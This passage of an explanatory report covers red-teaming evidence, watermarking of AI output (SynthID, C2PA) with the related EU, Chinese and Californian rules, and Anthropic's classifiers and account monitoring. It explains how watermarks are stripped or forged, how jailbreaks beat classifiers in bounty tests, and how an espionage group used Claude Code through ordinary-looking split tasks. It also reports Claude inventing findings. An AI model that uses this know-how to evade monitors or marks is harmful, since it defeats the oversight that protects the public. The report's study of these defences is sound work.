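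The evidence on the effects of examples and definitions comes from only five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. One model judged all the answers, and no people took part as attackers, so human testers might respond differently. The main patterns still recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model. They conclude that a success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it. That seems too strong for a rate of 90%, which would be alarming under almost any instructions, but it is fair when comparing two models that score 15% and 19%.

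Defenders of red-teaming can accept most of this and still reply that its purpose is to find faults, which are real however testers come across them. One reproducible jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, even without a representative sample of users, and the developer can start work on it the same day. Even Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises in their 2024 study had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

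Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is merely "performative" unless an organisation records each problem, decides how urgent it is, repairs it and checks that the repair has not caused a new one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that finding no failures can also be informative. A modest number of tests is enough to detect common failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, 299 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's view of the failure rate. Suppose the tester is unsure whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%. If the model passes all 520 tests in the popular AdvBench benchmark, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

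Even a huge benchmark is not enough to tell very low failure rates apart. For any failure rate below about 1 in 70,000, passing all 100,000 tests would shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. This matters most for catastrophic misuse, where a single failure could be too many.

Kaur suggests that skilled red teams could do better than random tests. If a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a new model reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, because the team would fail on 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. A model would have to pass about 4,400 benchmark tests in a row to provide equally strong evidence that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But a high attack success rate is not enough to make a red team's clean result convincing. If the team can also break 85% of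 safe models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

These percentages are illustrative. Measuring them for a real red team would require testing the same team on many models already known to be safe or unsafe. By December 2025, the UK institute had jailbroken every system it had tested, so it had no examples of models that could withstand its experts.

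## SynthID and the marking of AI-generated content, 2023–2026

A red team can find out whether an image generator will produce a fake photograph of a riot. But once someone has posted the photograph, the developer's filters and access controls can no longer affect it, and people who see it on another company's platform need a way to learn where it came from. The creator may not have broken any rule, since a harmless illustration can become deceptive when someone else reposts it as news.

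One approach is to search finished content for signs of AI, as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector did. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) warn that such detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often. The detectors also depend on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve. A developer could instead store everything its model writes and search the archive for matches, but that would mean keeping every user's conversations.

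In August 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced SynthID, a watermark added to images when an AI system produces them. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes its extension to text and video in May 2024. The text and image versions work differently because a program can slightly change millions of pixels in a photograph but can't make a similarly slight change to a word.

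### Green words and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Maryland, describes a simple text watermark. Before the model picks each token, the method divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, using a random number generator that starts from a number calculated from the previous token. The same previous token always gives the same lists, so anyone who knows the procedure can rebuild them later without access to the model.

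The simplest version forbids the model to use red tokens. This makes the watermark very easy to detect, but it spoils the text when the only suitable word is red. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model cannot write the name. A softer version adds a constant to the score of every green token before the model chooses. A constant of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the green word's chance would rise from 50% to 88%. A red word with a 99.9% chance would still have a 99.3% chance, so the model could nearly always write "Obama".

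A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. To test a text, a detector counts the green tokens and calculates:

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the green-token count normally varies by chance.

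If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens therefore has a z of 30/6.1, or 4.9. A 20-token text with 8 green tokens has the same 40% share, but its z is only 1.55. Kirchenbauer's team suggests a threshold of 4, which human text should pass about 3 times in 100,000. At a 40% share, a text needs 134 tokens, or about 100 words, to reach that threshold. A short social media post may therefore contain too little evidence to detect the watermark, even if a model wrote all of it.

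In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens each and detected 98.4% of them at that threshold. Most of the misses were predictable passages, often text the model had memorised from existing writing. The detector caught every text in the three quarters of the sample where the model had the most freedom of word choice.

The false positive rate is less certain than the formula suggests. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports that the test flagged unmarked text more often than its theory predicts. Repeated phrases can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography that uses the full name 50 times collects 50 green tokens from one coincidence. To correct for this, the Maryland team counts each repeated phrase once.

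A watermark is harder to detect when marked and unmarked writing are mixed. Suppose a student pastes the 200-token passage from the earlier example into an essay with 800 tokens of their own. The essay would have about 280 green tokens, against an expected 250, which gives a z-score of 2.2. A teacher who tested the passage alone would find the watermark, but testing every possible passage in every essay would produce more false alarms.

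### SynthID's tournament

SynthID's text version also uses a secret key and the preceding words to influence the choice of the next word. It holds a knockout tournament between words the model was already likely to use, instead of raising the scores of a list of words.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and". For a three-round tournament, the program draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. It might draw "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "wet" once. The key and the last four tokens determine three scores of 0 or 1 for each word, one per round:

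| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the word with the higher score for that round advances, and the program breaks ties at random. If "grey" is paired with "overcast" in the first round, "overcast" wins. If "grey" is paired with "grey", one copy advances whatever its score. Suppose the four first-round winners are "overcast" twice, "grey" and "wet". In the second round, "wet" beats one "overcast" and "grey" beats the other. "Grey" then beats "wet" in the final, so the model writes "grey".

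A detector with the key recalculates the scores of every word in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more because high-scoring words tend to win. When two different words meet in the first round, the winner has a 75% chance of having a score of 1, since it scores 0 only if both words do. When every candidate is the same word, as when a model completes "2 + 2 =", the tournament has no effect and leaves no evidence. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds, which provide more evidence per word than three.

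The tournament can leave the average probability of each word unchanged. Suppose a model would choose one word 90% of the time and another 10%, and a single round has two candidates. Both candidates are the common word 81% of the time, and there is one of each 18% of the time. Over many different contexts, each word wins half of these mixed rounds, so the tournament chooses the common word 81% + 9%, or 90%, of the time. The green-list method, with half the vocabulary green and a constant of 2, would raise the rarer word's average share from 10% to about 17%.

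This guarantee applies to individual answers. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard setting makes answers to the same request somewhat less varied. A stronger setting makes the watermark easier to detect but does change the model's word choices.

To see whether users noticed any difference, Google sent a random share of requests to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal number to an unmarked version. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

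The Gemini experiment is convincing evidence that the watermark does not cause a large loss of quality, because Google assigned requests at random and used real conversations. The experiment could have missed a subtle loss, since many people never rate a response, and those who do may be reacting to the facts more than the prose. It also did not measure how well the watermark survives in the essays and emails people make from Gemini's answers. Watermarking slowed text generation only slightly, by 0.57% on one model with a 30-round tournament.

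### Watermarks in images and signed records

SynthID marks an image after the generator has finished it. One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes across the pixels, and another, the decoder, learns to recognise them. Google trained both networks on pictures it had cropped, compressed or otherwise altered, so that the decoder would still work after ordinary editing. Because the encoder needs only a finished picture, it can mark the output of any generator, including another company's.

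The watermark can also carry a message, such as a code for the company whose system made the image. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues' *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a version for outside partners that stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. Google's researchers tested it on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration, including rotation, filters and added text. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images on average under the most severe alterations, it recognised 99.98% of marked images when the strength of the alterations varied and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. The best competing method recognised 90.62% and 83.37%.

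These are Google's results for its own product, and the alterations imitate changes made by ordinary users, not skilled attackers. A false positive rate of 0.1% is high for a large platform because it means about 1,000 false alarms for every million unmarked images. The researchers recommend allowing the detector to return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

Another way to mark AI-generated content is with provenance metadata. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. A program that creates or edits a file attaches a record called a Content Credential, which might state that a particular image generator made the picture on a certain date. The program signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed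 since.

A Content Credential can hold much more detail than a watermark, and a valid signature is very hard to produce without the secret key. But the record is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploading, resizing or changing the format of a file can also remove it. A SynthID watermark can survive a screenshot but reveals little beyond which company's system was involved. OpenAI has therefore put both in images from ChatGPT and its API since May 2026.

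If someone makes a picture with ChatGPT and sends the original file to a newspaper, the editor can read its Content Credential and learn which tool made it. A screenshot of the picture from a messaging app no longer has the credential, but the watermark may still link it to OpenAI.

Gowal and colleagues describe a third method that could help against forgery. The developer stores a fingerprint, or compact numerical description, of every image it generates. To pass off a real photograph as AI-generated, a forger would need both the right watermark and a close match in the developer's records. But storing fingerprints costs money, and accidental matches become more common as the collection grows, so the developer may have to delete old ones.

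### How marks go missing or mislead

People often remove watermarks without meaning to, by translating a chatbot's answer, rewriting it in their own words or quoting a single sentence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all three as reasons why text from Claude, its language model, may carry no detectable watermark. Six older Claude models also may not mark their output reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

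Someone who wants to remove a watermark from text can have another model paraphrase it. For images, they can use a second generator to reconstruct the picture, which may destroy the pattern. Google tests its image watermark against such attacks but aims only to make them expensive at scale, because it considers perfect security impossible. If researchers find a weakness, Google can update the decoder immediately, but a better encoder will protect only new images, not those already in circulation.

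A forger instead tries to make a detector find a mark in something the marked system did not produce. A politician could do this to dismiss a genuine but damaging photograph as AI-generated. SynthID's image pattern depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy from one image to another. Signed metadata resists forgery better, but a signature only proves who made a statement. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake.

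A genuine mark can also mislead. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's detector estimates whether Claude was involved in a text, but cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), raised the case of a press office that writes its own announcements and uses Claude only to tidy, translate or format them.

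Anthropic says the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, so light proofreading, such as correcting a few commas, probably changes too little for the detector to notice. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a press release that a person wrote in German could carry a full watermark in English. An employer or university that treated the mark as proof of authorship would accuse some people unfairly.

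Failing to find a mark is even weaker evidence. The text may come from a person, an older model, a company with a different key or a system with no watermark. OpenAI's public checker therefore returns an inconclusive result when it finds no mark.

### If dishonest producers leave the marks out

Watermarking depends on the developer's cooperation, so the people most likely to deceive may use a system that doesn't mark its output. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* raises this objection to OpenAI's new measures, which don't address pictures from less scrupulous sources. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because anyone who runs one can leave out the marking step.

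A hypothetical platform receives a million images a day, of which 300,000 are AI-generated. Of those, 240,000 come from tools that mark their output. The AI-generated images include 100 deliberate deceptions, but only 20 of these carry a mark because their makers mostly avoided such tools. A detector that read every mark correctly would identify 80% of the AI-generated images but only 20% of the deceptions. The other 80 deceptions would be among 760,000 unmarked images, most of them real photographs.

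The objection is therefore correct about determined deceivers, but marking ordinary content is still useful. The platform could label 240,000 images automatically, and its investigators could set those aside when looking for fakes of unknown origin. AI-generated images would make up about 8% of the remainder, compared with 30% of the full set. Labels would also help with images that were never meant to deceive. If an artist's picture of a flooded city spreads without its caption, a journalist can still learn from the watermark that it isn't a photograph.

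Some dishonest people will also use the best-known tools because they are convenient or produce better results. A mark makes their content identifiable if they don't know about it or don't bother to remove it. It would have helped with the 2023 fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon only if the creator had used a system that marks its output and the platforms had checked for the mark.

Watermarking also benefits AI developers, who may not want new models to learn from the output of old ones. Kirchenbauer's team gave this as a reason for watermarking text, and Google expects companies to run its image decoder when they collect training data. Watermarking can thus support the older practice of checking data as well as inform the public.

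The labels could also do harm if people start to assume that unlabeled content is real. Skilled forgers would benefit from that assumption, which becomes more natural as honest companies mark more of their content. Platforms can reduce the danger by explaining that a missing label proves nothing, but that explanation is hard to fit beside a picture.

### What the EU requires

Marking is no longer optional for companies in the EU. Article 50 of the AI Act gives different duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. If a newspaper illustrates an article with an image from ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer.

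| Who | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployer | Label deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places or events | 2 August 2026 |
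| Deployer | Label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The law exempts providers from marking the output of tools that only help with standard editing. It also exempts publishers from labelling a text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The second exemption makes sense for a newspaper that already answers for its errors, but it means readers will often see no label on an article that a model largely wrote.

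The December date came from an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which gave existing systems four more months to start marking their output. Most of the chatbots and image generators people used in summer 2026 were in this group, according to Ball (2026) in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. On the day the extension ended, the EU also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a harm that labelling the images would not undo.

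Article 50 sets the goal but does not name a technique. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), one part covers how providers should record the origin of content, and the other covers how deployers should label deepfakes and text on public matters. A company can refuse to sign and comply in some other way, but the law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for proving compliance.

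About 190 organisations had signed by August, according to Anthropic. Anthropic, one of the signatories, plans to put a version of SynthID's watermark in Claude's text and attach Content Credentials to supported files. It also plans to give regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other groups access to its text detector.

The code revived the argument about quality, with some critics saying that a watermark must by definition make writing worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the drafters discussed a threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The tournament can influence each choice without changing how often the model uses each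 word, so a watermark does not by definition make writing worse. A very short text offers few choices, so a provider would have to distort them to leave a detectable pattern.

OpenAI has been more hesitant than Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations" and sets out a phased introduction, with researchers getting access to the detector first. OpenAI is introducing its watermark in the EU, while Anthropic applies its own worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

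Ball criticises the arrangement as "Machine-Only Transparency". A provider can obey the law completely, yet a person who receives a marked picture from a friend learns nothing from the mark, because only software can see it. The criticism is fair for text, because most people cannot use the detectors. Companies have a reason to restrict access, since someone trying to remove a watermark could use a public detector to check whether each attempt had worked. Google opened its image detector to everyone two days after Ball's article appeared, but people still have to be suspicious enough of a picture to upload it.

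### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the EU's. They require visible labels on content that might confuse the public and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. The EU's Article 50 puts no such general duty on platforms. China's rules also forbid people to maliciously delete or forge the labels. They deal more directly with the problem Ball describes, but the Chinese government also censors online speech and could use better tracing of content for that purpose.

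California's AI Transparency Act covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed hidden information about origin in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free public detector. The act does not cover text. A later amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules, and from 2027 requires large platforms to show users the available provenance information.

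### How much content carries a mark

By autumn 2026, several large competitors were using the same image watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow soon. Anyone can now upload an image, video or recording to Google's detector and check it for marks from all of them. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but membership does not show how many attach credentials to their files or preserve the ones they receive.

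In May 2026, Google said it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. By 7 October, the figure was more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, systems using SynthID marked an average of nearly 600 million items a day between the two announcements.

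Those figures do not measure what share of AI-generated content carries a mark, because they exclude the output of systems without SynthID. They also count items at creation, including the many pictures that people generate and then discard. To estimate the share of AI-generated posts that carry a mark, researchers would have to take a random sample of posts, establish independently which were AI-generated and then check those for marks. The second step is difficult because AI-generated content is hard to identify without a mark.

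People check far fewer items than companies mark. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's services handle over a million detection requests a day. That is about one check for every 600 new marks. Most pictures don't need checking, but the gap suggests that watermarks will reach a large audience only if platforms read them automatically and show the result. Platforms may have little commercial reason to do so. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose comments Uuk summarises, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

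## Claude and the continuous monitoring of users, 2025–2026

A watermark can link a deceptive picture to the system that made it, but it does not stop the same person from making another. To stop that person, a company has to notice the misuse and close the account, as OpenAI was already doing with GPT-3 customers by 2022.

Anthropic monitors the use of its Claude models in two ways, which it listed as separate protections in May 2025. Classifiers screen each exchange and can cut off an answer while Claude is still writing it. A slower process looks for patterns across many conversations and accounts, and investigators then decide whom to ban.

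### Screening each exchange

Anthropic calls its fast filters Constitutional Classifiers because they are based on a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. As Sharma, Tong and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules cover what users may and may not ask for. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

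A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers that fit each category. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on all of these examples, along with harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers do not learn to block all chemistry.

People had to label real images for DALL·E 2's filter. Synthetic examples work better for detecting requests about weapons because real requests are rare. Anthropic can also respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples.

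The first version had two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for Claude's answer. The second ran as the answer appeared and estimated, after every token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. The system has to stop a harmful answer early because the company can't take back words the user has already read.

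Anthropic first asked people to try to break a prototype. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to use.

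Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version and attacked it with software-generated jailbreaks. These succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, according to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, equivalent to 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the increase was not statistically significant.

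The best of these results came from two versions of the filter. The version that people spent thousands of hours failing to break refused nearly half of all requests. The practical version, which hardly ever blocked an innocent user, had faced only automated attacks.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past classifiers guarding against chemical weapons. The classifiers held for five days. By the end, four participants had got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who had passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Real attackers would have had a harder time, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

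### A cheap check before an expensive one

An answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in light of the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Screening this way took 50% more computation, so the researchers added a lighter check first and sent only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

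In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude's network already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to refuse. About 0.05% of all exchanges would end in a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

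| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check of the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

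Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few jailbreaks. Even if the final version had been no safer than the first, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or no high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, where the average would have been 3.7. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed between rounds.

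Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Nobody found one for the third version during its official test either, but experts working outside the prize programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also reported that the refusal rate for harmless requests had fallen by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the first version in the table, a retrained system with the old design, refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall therefore probably came from changes other than the new design, such as where Anthropic set the thresholds. The final version refused slightly more requests than the two before it.

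### Why one alarm is not enough

A mistaken ban or report to the authorities can harm an innocent user much more than a wrong refusal, which withholds one answer. Before taking either step, a company needs to know how many of its alarms are false.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million conversations are harmful. A detector with 95% recall catches 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is harmful, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

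Suppose the company runs a second check of the same quality on the flagged conversations. It keeps 95% of the 95 real cases, or about 90, and 0.1% of the 10,000 false ones, or about 10. Nine in ten of the remaining alarms are real, but the second check misses five more harmful conversations. If a person needs five minutes to review an alarm, total review time falls from about 840 hours to about 8.

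This works only if the second check is independent, meaning it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the second check is certain to flag 10% of the harmless conversations that the first flags by mistake, such as a historian's questions about nerve gas. About 1,000 false alarms would remain alongside the 90 real ones, so only 8% of alarms would be real.

Two classifiers trained on the same examples are unlikely to be fully independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier were less alike than scores from two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier caught more jailbreaks. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is better evidence about missed harm than about false alarms.

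A second check is more likely to avoid the first one's mistakes if it has more information. When Anthropic introduced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, it wrongly flagged some discussions of current events. A second system reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly classified those discussions as harmless.

### Patterns across accounts

The second system uses hierarchical summarisation, which Anthropic developed to monitor versions of Claude that can operate a computer. Software summarises each interaction, then summarises groups of those summaries, so reviewers can see how people use the model without reading every exchange.

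The method can reveal harm that does not appear in any single exchange. A person who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but thousands of such requests may come from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

When something looks suspicious, Anthropic's investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who they were. They ban the accounts involved, use what they learn to improve the classifiers, and sometimes share it with governments. Some leads come from outside partners or public sources rather than Anthropic's own software.

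Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case in which fast, automated monitoring led to a slower investigation. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic kept investigating because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

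Another case, a network of more than 20 dating apps, would have been much harder to detect with a classifier that judged only the text of one exchange. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. The apps' owner deceived users by advertising the service as fully human, but no exchange showed this.

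Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic had reported for the previous six months. Anthropic also bans people for signing up from an unsupported country or breaking its terms of service, and a reseller can create thousands of accounts, so the increase doesn't mean that dangerous misuse grew eightfold. For comparison, an Anthropic study of hacking and other cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year.

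Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The error rate for genuine customers could be much higher than 0.4%, because people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, and some wrongly banned customers probably leave without appealing.

This monitoring also includes hash lists, which LAION used to clean its dataset. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in those six months. Of these, 12,614 came from matching users' uploads with known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for images not yet on any list.

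### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

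Each task the group gave Claude looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, which became visible only over many requests. At the peak, Claude handled several requests a second, too fast for a person to have typed them.

Anthropic spent ten days establishing the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for flagging cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect such campaigns earlier. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after the first signs of the campaign.

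The monitoring stopped the group from using those accounts, but only after it had broken into several organisations. Anthropic did not publish when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed. That length of time would be one of the most useful figures for judging the slow kind of monitoring.

Some security specialists complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont had pointed out that the company published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team,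 replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others.

Sharing the information privately may have protected the organisations that received it, but it did not help anyone else or let independent researchers test Anthropic's conclusions. The company's 2026 report disclosed more, listing malware names, web domains and other traces for some operations.

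Critics also questioned how much Claude had done by itself. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often people had to step in or which tasks ordinary software could have done as well. Klein acknowledged that people had done the hardest part, building the system that directed Claude, and had checked its results. Claude sometimes invented findings, including passwords that did not work. Klein still thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

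This dispute matters more for forecasts of future attacks than for monitoring, since Anthropic had reason to ban the accounts whether Claude did 90% of the work or 30%. But Anthropic had to correct its announcement a day after publication because it had described "thousands of requests per second" when it meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second. An outside reviewer with access to the records might have caught an error that large.

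The attribution to China also comes from Anthropic. Klein cited the choice of targets, similarities with earlier Chinese operations, and the attackers' hours, which were mostly office hours with weekends off. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when the company was likely to notice, and suggested that the attackers wanted publicity.

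### Privacy, mistaken blocks and blind spots

To find patterns across conversations, a company has to keep them and sometimes read them. Some services that provide Claude offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what customers write. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but the covert platform for life scientists used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic now argues that it cannot safely offer advanced help with biology unless it retains some data.

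Continuous monitoring may cover people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In its report, Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its five biology cases and did not accuse them of intending harm. It had still examined their work, banned accounts and, in at least one case, passed its findings to governments.

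False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' mistaken refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and the later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million exchanges. If toxicologists and virologists accounted for 2,000 of those exchanges and received all 500 refusals, the system would block a quarter of their requests and nobody else's. To reduce this problem, Anthropic exempts some users from these classifiers after checking their organisation and its security.

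Even perfect monitoring could not always establish what a request is for. Two of the biology cases involved research on venoms and toxins that might lead to painkillers or to poisons. The classifiers allowed most of this research by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm.

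Splitting a harmful project into ordinary-looking tasks creates a similar difficulty. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian group, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group divided the work among smaller sessions. Summaries can help the company connect the tasks, but only if it has kept the records and can tell that the accounts are linked.

A ban may not last, either. The operator of the platform for life scientists was back within days, and it changed its software so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' models instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a user blocked by one company may get help from another.

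Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local computers with a different model, so the ban did not affect it.

### Duties to monitor and report

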